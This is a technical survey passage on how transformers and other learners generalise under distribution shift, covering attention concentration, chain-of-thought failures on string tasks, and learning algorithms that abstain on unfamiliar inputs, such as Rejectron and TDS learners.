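In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian to decide whether every number in a list is positive. When a list contained the number 70, nearly all the attention went to it, and the model answered that every number was positive regardless of the others. The model could still classify individual numbers correctly.

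For the polynomial task, Naim and colleagues measured the effective number of tokens the query attends to, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, where the $a_j$ are the attention weights. This number is $n$ when attention is uniform over $n$ tokens and 1 when a single token receives all the attention. When queries were drawn from $-9$ to 9 and the examples were left unchanged, the first-layer average fell to about 1.8.

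They also analyse a single softmax layer as the query $x$ grows. Suppose the layer embeds each number $t$ as $t$ times a fixed vector. In a given attention head, the query's score with itself is then $\alpha x^2$, and its score with another number $x_j$ in the prompt is $\alpha x x_j$. If $\alpha$ is positive, $x^2$ eventually dominates and the head attends only to the query. If $\alpha$ is negative, the head attends only to the smallest number in the prompt when $x$ is large and positive, or to the largest when $x$ is large and negative. The output of all heads together has the form

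$$x\,a+b_{\pm}+o(1),$$

where $a$ depends on the weights and the prompt's length but not on the examples, and only $b_\pm$ depends on the examples. The functions $2x$ and $3x$ have correct answers that differ by $x$, but the layer's outputs for the two prompts differ by a bounded amount however large $x$ becomes. This helps explain why, as the query grows, the full model's predictions settle at limits that don't depend on the examples.

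The evidence that concentration causes the collapse is much weaker. The attention measurements come from shifted queries, but the errors in the tables come from larger coefficients. Reducing the concentration also didn't help. Dividing all scores by 2 in the trained model gave an error of about 30 at $\sigma=10$, and so did training from scratch with flatter attention.

The model with neither attention nor final normalisation is the most informative, because its errors are larger than the transformer's even though it lacks both suspected mechanisms. It averages a learned summary of each example and passes the result, with the query, through an ordinary feedforward network. The simplest explanation is probably that training on coefficients between $-1$ and 1 doesn't determine what a flexible network computes outside that range, an ambiguity that affects any learner. The version with built-in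 ridge regression succeeds because its designers fixed the rule for using the labels in advance.

A better scoring function may still help on some tasks. The *SSA* paper replaces the exponential in the softmax with $(1+b|s|)^{\pm m}$ for a score $s$, where the exponent takes the sign of $s$ and the model learns $b$ and $m$. With $b=1$ and $m=2$, a score of 10 gets 121 times the weight of a score of 0, compared with about 22,000 times under the exponential. Naim and colleagues report substantially better results with this function on both of their tasks, including linear regression with larger coefficients.

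### What this implies for theorems about linear attention

Linear attention, as the proofs define it, has no softmax or normalisation layer, so neither mechanism affects it. The one-layer predictor that Zhang and colleagues analysed is exactly linear in the labels, so larger coefficients don't change its relative error. It still fails the distribution-independent standard because changing the variance of the inputs changes its predicted slope.

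The experiments therefore don't contradict those theorems, but they do limit how far the theorems apply. The linear-attention model in the table also contained a transformer's other standard components, including feedforward blocks and normalisation layers, which aren't linear in the labels. It failed almost exactly as the softmax version did. A proof about a network made only of linear attention doesn't cover a standard network that uses linear attention as one component.

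### Chains of thought on strings of letters

A model that writes out a chain of thought might solve a new problem by combining steps it already knows. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two operations on strings of letters. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. To rotate and then shift APPL, the model has to write NCCY and then CCYN.

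After training on three of the four possible two-step combinations, models solved every problem with those combinations but only 0.01% of problems with the fourth. When the fourth combination was two shifts, models always produced the correct intermediate string but almost never the correct final answer. In training, every problem that began with a shift had a rotation as its second step, so a model that always rotates after shifting would fit the training data perfectly. Such a model would still answer correctly for 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, including ANAN. That is about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01% and so could explain all of the reported accuracy.

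Conversely, models trained only to rotate and then shift always gave the right answer when asked to shift and then rotate, but their intermediate string was always wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When Zhao and colleagues instead used shifting and reversing, where the order matters, accuracy on the swapped order was 0% for both the intermediate string and the answer.

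Changes of length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings solved none of the strings with three or five letters. This doesn't conflict with the theorems on length generalisation, which require training on every length up to some limit.

Models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct.

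| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the prompt | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the prompt | 1.09% | 0.22% |

The noise consisted of inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. Some of this format shift is a length shift, because deleting an instruction can turn a two-step problem into a one-step problem. In the models trained from scratch, accuracy on a new combination recovered quickly when about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data contained that combination.

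Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem that bounds the test loss. The bound is the sum of the training loss, a sampling term and $2H$ times the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, where $H$ is the largest possible loss. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. For a combination that never occurs in training, this distance is 1, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and is useless. The proof also treats the trained network as if it didn't depend on the training sample, so the theorem is false for a network that memorises its data.

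### When learned steps do combine

A positive result by Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, shows what was missing from the letter task. Their model trains on single steps and then applies the same predictor $T$ times to solve a problem whose complete chain never occurred in training. Let $R_i$ be the average loss on step $i$ when all earlier steps are correct, $k$ the number of tokens per step and $H$ the largest possible loss. Then

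$$R_{\text{final}}\le\frac{Hk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^T R_i .$$

The proof bounds the probability that each step is the first wrong one. If the model's most likely token is wrong, the correct token has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that token is at least $\log 2$. The step's average loss over its $k$ tokens is then at least $(\log 2)/k$, so step $i$ is the first wrong one with probability at most $kR_i/\log 2$. Adding these probabilities gives the bound. With one token per step, ten steps, $R_i=0.001$ and $H=4.6$, the final loss is at most about 0.07.

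One predictor learns from all $T$ steps, so the sampling error in the sum grows only like $\sqrt{T/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples per step. If individual steps are distributed differently in training than in testing, the bound gains a term for each step that measures the difference.

The theorem requires the state before each step to look like a state from training. After the first of two shifts in the letter task, the current string and the remaining instruction form a familiar state. But the model's input also includes the original query, with its unfamiliar pair of instructions. A model restricted to the current state could not use the misleading pattern. This is consistent with experiments by Liang and colleagues on symbolic tasks and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which writing out the current state was crucial.

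### Small models and broad training data

The obvious objection is that small models trained on narrow synthetic data reveal little about models trained on a large part of the internet. Goedecke argues in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a reply to the chain-of-thought study, that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason at all. He adds that the letter task requires only a fixed computation, so the model never has to choose between approaches or notice a mistake and start again. He also criticises the study for not comparing the model with people, who often reason badly outside their own field.

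The experiments with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters address the point about size but not the one about breadth. The larger models answered these problems at random before fine-tuning, which used about three million examples in one narrow format. Those examples were therefore the only data from which the models could have learned what the instructions meant. The results show that narrow training generalises badly even in a large model, but they don't show that broad training does too.

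The *SSA* paper has mixed evidence on breadth. Naim and colleagues argue that scale doesn't solve the problem, but LLaMA 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning on their list task, handled the large numbers that had misled the small models, and LLaMA 3.3 70B did better on them with prompting alone. Both still failed on lists longer than those in their training data or prompt. The 70B model also did worse on linear functions than the small transformers trained for that task.

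Researchers have strong opinions about the newest models but have run few controlled tests on them. Every researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) accepted that negative results, especially on smaller open models, may not carry over to the latest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributed one well-known set of failures, which Apple researchers reported in 2025, to a training quirk that he said doesn't affect models from GPT-5.5 onwards. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that reasoning models still work mostly by approximate retrieval from their training data, though he doesn't dispute their successes, which include solving an open mathematical problem in May 2026.

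Such successes are good evidence that broad training extends what a model can do, but they don't test the distribution-independent definition, which requires correct answers on every valid input. Testing for a distribution shift is also difficult when the training data are secret. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test is from the training data of commercial models.

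The objection is weaker for small transformers that people use directly as predictors. Naim and colleagues cite examples in tabular data, reinforcement learning and scientific estimation. Many of these models train on synthetic tasks and are then applied to real data whose scale and range nobody controlled, so they can face shifts much like those in the polynomial experiments.

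## Testing the new data or declining to answer

A model facing uncontrolled distribution shifts would be safer if it could decline to answer. With that option, learning theory can guarantee low error under every test distribution, however far it is from the training distribution. Distance-based bounds get worse as the two distributions move apart, but in these results the learner handles the shift by declining more inputs. In most of them, it must also see unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to decline.

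### Two error rates

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning, which takes its name from the training law $P$ and the test law $Q$. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. Labels are 0 or 1, and the same unknown rule $f$, from a known class $\mathcal C$, produces them in training and in test. The learner returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify. Two rates measure its performance:

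$$\mathrm{rej}_P = \Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S], \qquad \mathrm{err}_Q = \Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne f(x)\ \text{and}\ x\in S].$$

A PQ learner must keep their sum below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $P$, every $Q$ and every $f$ in $\mathcal C$.

The guarantee limits rejections on the training law $P$, rather than the test law $Q$, because no learner can ensure few rejections on $Q$ without risking errors. If $Q$ produces inputs on which two rules disagree, and both rules fit the training data equally well, the learner has to decline nearly everything or risk being wrong. The rejection rate on $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{rej}_P$, the rate on $P$, plus the total variation distance between the two laws. With $\mathrm{rej}_P = 1\%$ and a distance of 0.3, the learner declines at most 31% of test inputs. If the supports are disjoint, the distance is 1 and the learner may decline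 every test input.

### Rejectron on ten training points

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, looks for rules that fit the training data but contradict $h$ on the test inputs:

1. Choose $h$ from $\mathcal C$ with the lowest training error, and start by accepting every input.
2. Find the rule $c$ in $\mathcal C$ with the highest score. The score is the share of test inputs that are still accepted and on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, minus $n+1$ times the share of training inputs on which they disagree.
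3. If the score is at most $\varepsilon$, stop. Otherwise reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and return to step 2.

The factor $n+1$ makes a single disagreement on the training data outweigh any gain on the test data.

Suppose each rule in $\mathcal C$ assigns label 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. The training inputs 4, 4.4, 5, 5.6 and 6 have label 1, and the inputs 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 have label 0. Let $h$ be the rule whose interval runs from 4 to 6, and let $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The test inputs are 1.5, 3, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 7, 7.1, 7.2, 8.5 and 9.5.

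The interval from 3 to 7.2 also fits all ten training examples, but it disagrees with $h$ at 3, 7, 7.1 and 7.2. Its score is 0.4, so Rejectron declines those four inputs and everything else between 3 and 4 or between 6 and 7.2. No interval that fits the training data disagrees with $h$ on the other six, so the algorithm stops. $h$ labels those six correctly whichever interval is the true one.

If 3 were the only disputed input among the ten, the highest score would be 0.1. Rejectron would then accept 3 and might label it wrongly, because the guarantee allows a share $\varepsilon$ of errors.

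The general proof of accuracy uses the true rule $f$, which is a candidate in step 2 and never disagrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ accepted and got wrong more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, $f$ would score above $\varepsilon$ and the algorithm would continue.

Rejectron also never rejects a training input, and each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The accepted set therefore depends on a limited number of rules from $\mathcal C$. If $\mathcal C$ is simple enough, a set that contains the whole training sample must contain most of $P$ as well. The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that rules in $\mathcal C$ can label in every possible way. It is 2 for intervals. With a suitable choice of $\varepsilon$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with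 probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{rej}_P\le\varepsilon^*,\qquad \mathrm{err}_Q\le 2\varepsilon^*,\qquad \varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals, with a million examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the learner declines at most 1.5% of training inputs and errs on at most 3.1% of test inputs, whatever $Q$ is. Without a shift, the error would fall like $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes.

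### Why the learner needs the test inputs

In the interval example, a cautious learner could decline everything between 2 and 4 and between 6 and 8 without seeing any test inputs. But if all the training labels are 0, a short interval of 1s could lie between any two training inputs. Without test inputs to show which gaps it needs to consider, the learner would have to decline almost everything to be safe against every $Q$.

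They also expose an opponent who finds one mistake and repeats it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with images of eight handwritten lowercase letters. Half of the test images were ordinary. The other half were thousands of almost identical copies of one misclassified image per letter in one experiment, and capital letters in a second.

They used a simplified, single-round method. A second classifier learned to tell training images from test images, and the method declined any image that clearly looked like test data. With a suitable threshold, it kept both rates low in both experiments. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had an error of 0.81% on the capitals but also declined 21% of ordinary letters. It failed on the repeated mistakes. The simplified method has no guarantee, and it was paired with a random forest and a small convolutional network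 as classifiers.

### Rejecting the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow a coarser kind of refusal. Their learner, called a TDS learner, either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and returns a classifier for every input. It has to satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on $Q$.
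- **Completeness:** if $Q = P$, the learner accepts.

Any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner that runs the PQ learner with both rates at most $\varepsilon$, draws fresh test inputs, and accepts if at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of them fall outside $S$. With $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ fresh inputs, sampling error is unlikely to exceed $\varepsilon$. If $Q = P$, the true share outside $S$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so the TDS learner accepts. If it accepts, the true share is at most $3\varepsilon$, so even if $h$ is wrong on every input outside $S$, its total error is at most $4\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, about 23,000 fresh inputs are enough to guarantee an error of at most 4% when the learner accepts.

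Completeness is a weak requirement because it allows the learner to reject harmless shifts. For example, doubling every input doesn't change which side of a plane through the origin it lies on, but a TDS learner may still reject the doubled data.

Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for several classes when the training distribution $P$ is a named one, such as a Gaussian. Their general method compares moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates. It rejects if the low-degree moments of the test inputs differ from those of $P$, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same under both distributions when the moments match. Extending this to the true rule $f$ requires two low-degree polynomials, one never above $f$ and one never below it, with a small average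 squared gap under $P$.

Some classes have no efficient tester even for a named training distribution. A monotone function of $d$ bits never changes from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. Suppose the training labels are all 0 and the test inputs come from a hidden collection of $2^{0.1d}$ random strings. A small sample from that collection looks like a sample from all strings, so a learner that accepts uniform test data must accept this sample too. But a monotone function can assign 1 to the whole collection and, almost certainly, 0 to every training string. Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS learner for this class needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ training or test examples, which is about a trillion for 1,000 bits.

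### From rejecting a set to rejecting single inputs

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that when the guarantee has to hold for every training distribution, declining individual inputs is harder than declining a whole set by at most a polynomial factor in running time.

Suppose a TDS learner uses $m$ test inputs and rejects the test distribution $Q$. It must accept the training distribution $P$, so replacing $m$ inputs from $P$ with $m$ inputs from $Q$, one at a time, lowers its probability of accepting. At least one replacement accounts for on the order of $1/m$ of the change. That replacement gives a test that tells a single training input from a single test input slightly better than chance.

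The algorithm uses many such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and runs the TDS learner again in each region. If the learner accepts in a region, its classifier is accurate there. If training inputs rarely fall in a region, the algorithm declines to answer for every input in it. If test inputs rarely fall in a region, the algorithm can make any prediction there.

The procedure requires a polynomial but large amount of computation. It uses on the order of $m^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ successive levels of tests, which is about 4.6 million for $m = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, before constants.

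### Hard without assumptions, easy with queries

A halfspace labels an input by which side of a plane it lies on. Without a shift, halfspaces are among the easiest classes to learn. Rejectron also needs few examples for them, but step 2 is computationally hard because it requires finding the halfspace that contradicts $h$ on as many test inputs as possible.

The equivalence shows that rejecting the whole test set doesn't avoid this difficulty. If the training distribution is arbitrary, a TDS learner for halfspaces could also learn intersections of about $1/\varepsilon$ halfspaces, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for intersections of even two. The obstacle remains even when there is a gap between the two classes. These results assume that the other problems are hard, which most theorists believe but no one has proved.

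Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the learner ask for the label of any point it chooses before it sees the test inputs. For a halfspace $\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ and all inputs have length 1, the learner uses the labels of random Gaussian points to compute an estimate $\hat w$ within $\gamma/3$ of $w$. It answers on an input $x$ only when $|\hat w\cdot x|\ge 2\gamma/3$. Since $w\cdot x$ and $\hat w\cdot x$ differ by at most $\gamma/3$, they then have the same sign, so every answer is correct.

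Many training inputs may lie too close to the plane to pass that test. The algorithm therefore changes coordinates so that a reasonable share of the remaining inputs lie further away, answers those, and repeats. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension, but with the constants in the proof, it needs about 2.4 billion queries for ten dimensions and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$.

This learner doesn't need the test inputs. With high probability over training, it correctly answers every input it accepts, so the guarantee holds for every test distribution at once.

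### Filtering the test data

Assumptions about the training law $P$ also make PQ learning efficient. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that allows any test law but requires $P$ to be known and hypercontractive, which means that low-degree polynomials of the inputs rarely take values far above their typical size. Gaussian and other log-concave laws qualify, as do independent random bits. The algorithm also assumes that each rule can be bounded above and below by polynomials with a small average gap between them, which is a weaker condition than the small average squared gap that earlier algorithms required.

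The algorithm first fits a classifier $\hat f$ to the training data. It then searches for a polynomial whose average size is much larger on the test data than on the training data, where inputs that $\hat f$ labels 0 contribute zero to both averages. If it finds one, it declines to answer on the inputs labelled 1 where the polynomial is largest, which removes far more test data than training data. It does the same with the two labels exchanged, and repeats until no such polynomial remains.

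The algorithm allows the remaining test data to differ from the training data in some respects. If training inputs are uniform between $-1$ and 1, test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and $\hat f$ assigns 1 to positive inputs, then this average is exactly twice as large in testing for every nonnegative polynomial, because all the test inputs count towards it but only half of the training inputs do. A bounded factor like this is acceptable because it multiplies the error by at most a similar factor.

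The improvement is largest for DNF formulas, rules of the form "these bits are set, or those bits are set, or ...". For a formula with $s$ such alternatives on $d$ uniformly random bits, with constant error and rejection rates, the running time falls from about $d^{\sqrt s}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$.

Noisy labels weaken the guarantee considerably. With a rejection rate of at most $\eta$ on $P$, Chandrasekaran and colleagues bound the test error by

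$$\lambda_{\mathrm{test}}+\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{train}}+\mathrm{opt}}{\eta}+\varepsilon,$$

where $\lambda_{\mathrm{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{test}}$ are the errors of the best single rule for both laws, and $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest possible training error. If all three are 1% and $\eta = 5\%$, the bound is 41% plus $\varepsilon$. Allowing 14% rejections lowers it to about 15%. Much of this loss is unavoidable: Goldwasser and colleagues showed that with 1% noise, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below about 3.5%.

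### Stopping partway through a sequence

Goel and colleagues extend Rejectron to sequential decisions, where a program copies an expert's actions in an environment that may change. The program is given the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only the states the expert visits in the test environment. It must rarely stop early in the training environment, and its expected cost before it stops in the test environment must be close to the expert's.

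Applying Rejectron separately at each of $H$ steps requires a number of records proportional to $H^2$. SeqRejectron instead chooses one policy that fits the training records and a small set of other policies that also fit them, called "validators". It follows the first policy until one of the validators would act differently.

The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task, because the bound comes from a symmetry argument. If $K+1$ policies are drawn at random from the same distribution, one to represent the expert and $K$ to serve as validators, the chance that the expert is strictly the first to disagree with the chosen policy is at most $1/(K+1)$. A minimax argument turns this into a way of choosing validators that works for every possible expert. With 99 validators, the chosen policy continues past the expert's first disagreement on at most about 1% of the recorded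 test sequences.

For deterministic policies, the stopping rate and the excess cost both fall as $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The length $H$ matters only through the largest possible total cost. The cost measure ignores everything that happens after the program stops, so the guarantee is useful only where stopping is safe.

### What a transformer version would require

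The main results of these five papers concern general function classes, simple rules and policies, not transformers specifically. In principle, the bound for Rejectron covers any transformer that gives yes-or-no answers and has a fixed number of finite-precision weights. A network with a million 16-bit weights has at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so the VC dimension of the class is at most 16 million. With a VC dimension of 16 million, bringing $\varepsilon^*$ down to 0.1 takes about 350 billion training examples and as many test inputs.

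With less data, an architecture may be flexible enough to fit any labels on the training and test inputs together. Some setting of its weights would then match $h$ on every training input and differ from it on every new test input. Rejectron would find such a setting in the first round and decline to answer on all the new inputs, even if $Q = P$. To be useful, Rejectron would have to search only networks that compute suitably simple functions, but the theory of length generalisation shows how hard it is to say which functions training favours.

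Gradient descent may also fail to find the most damaging alternative. If it does, the algorithm stops too early and accepts inputs on which $h$ is wrong. So if a second transformer is trained to contradict the first on test data, a disagreement is a good reason to abstain, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the first is correct. The polynomial methods avoid this search, but their efficient guarantees cover classes such as halfspaces and DNF formulas.

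For some tasks, the structure of the problem allows a simpler test. In noiseless linear regression, for example, a linear-attention model could decline to answer whenever the error bound computed from a prompt's residuals exceeds a chosen tolerance. This test requires no other test prompts.

The general methods that rely on test inputs are better suited to work that arrives in batches, such as a folder of scans, than to a chatbot that has to answer at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the check afterwards, for example once a day on the images a moderation system has already classified. That can identify doubtful answers for review, but people may have acted on them by then.
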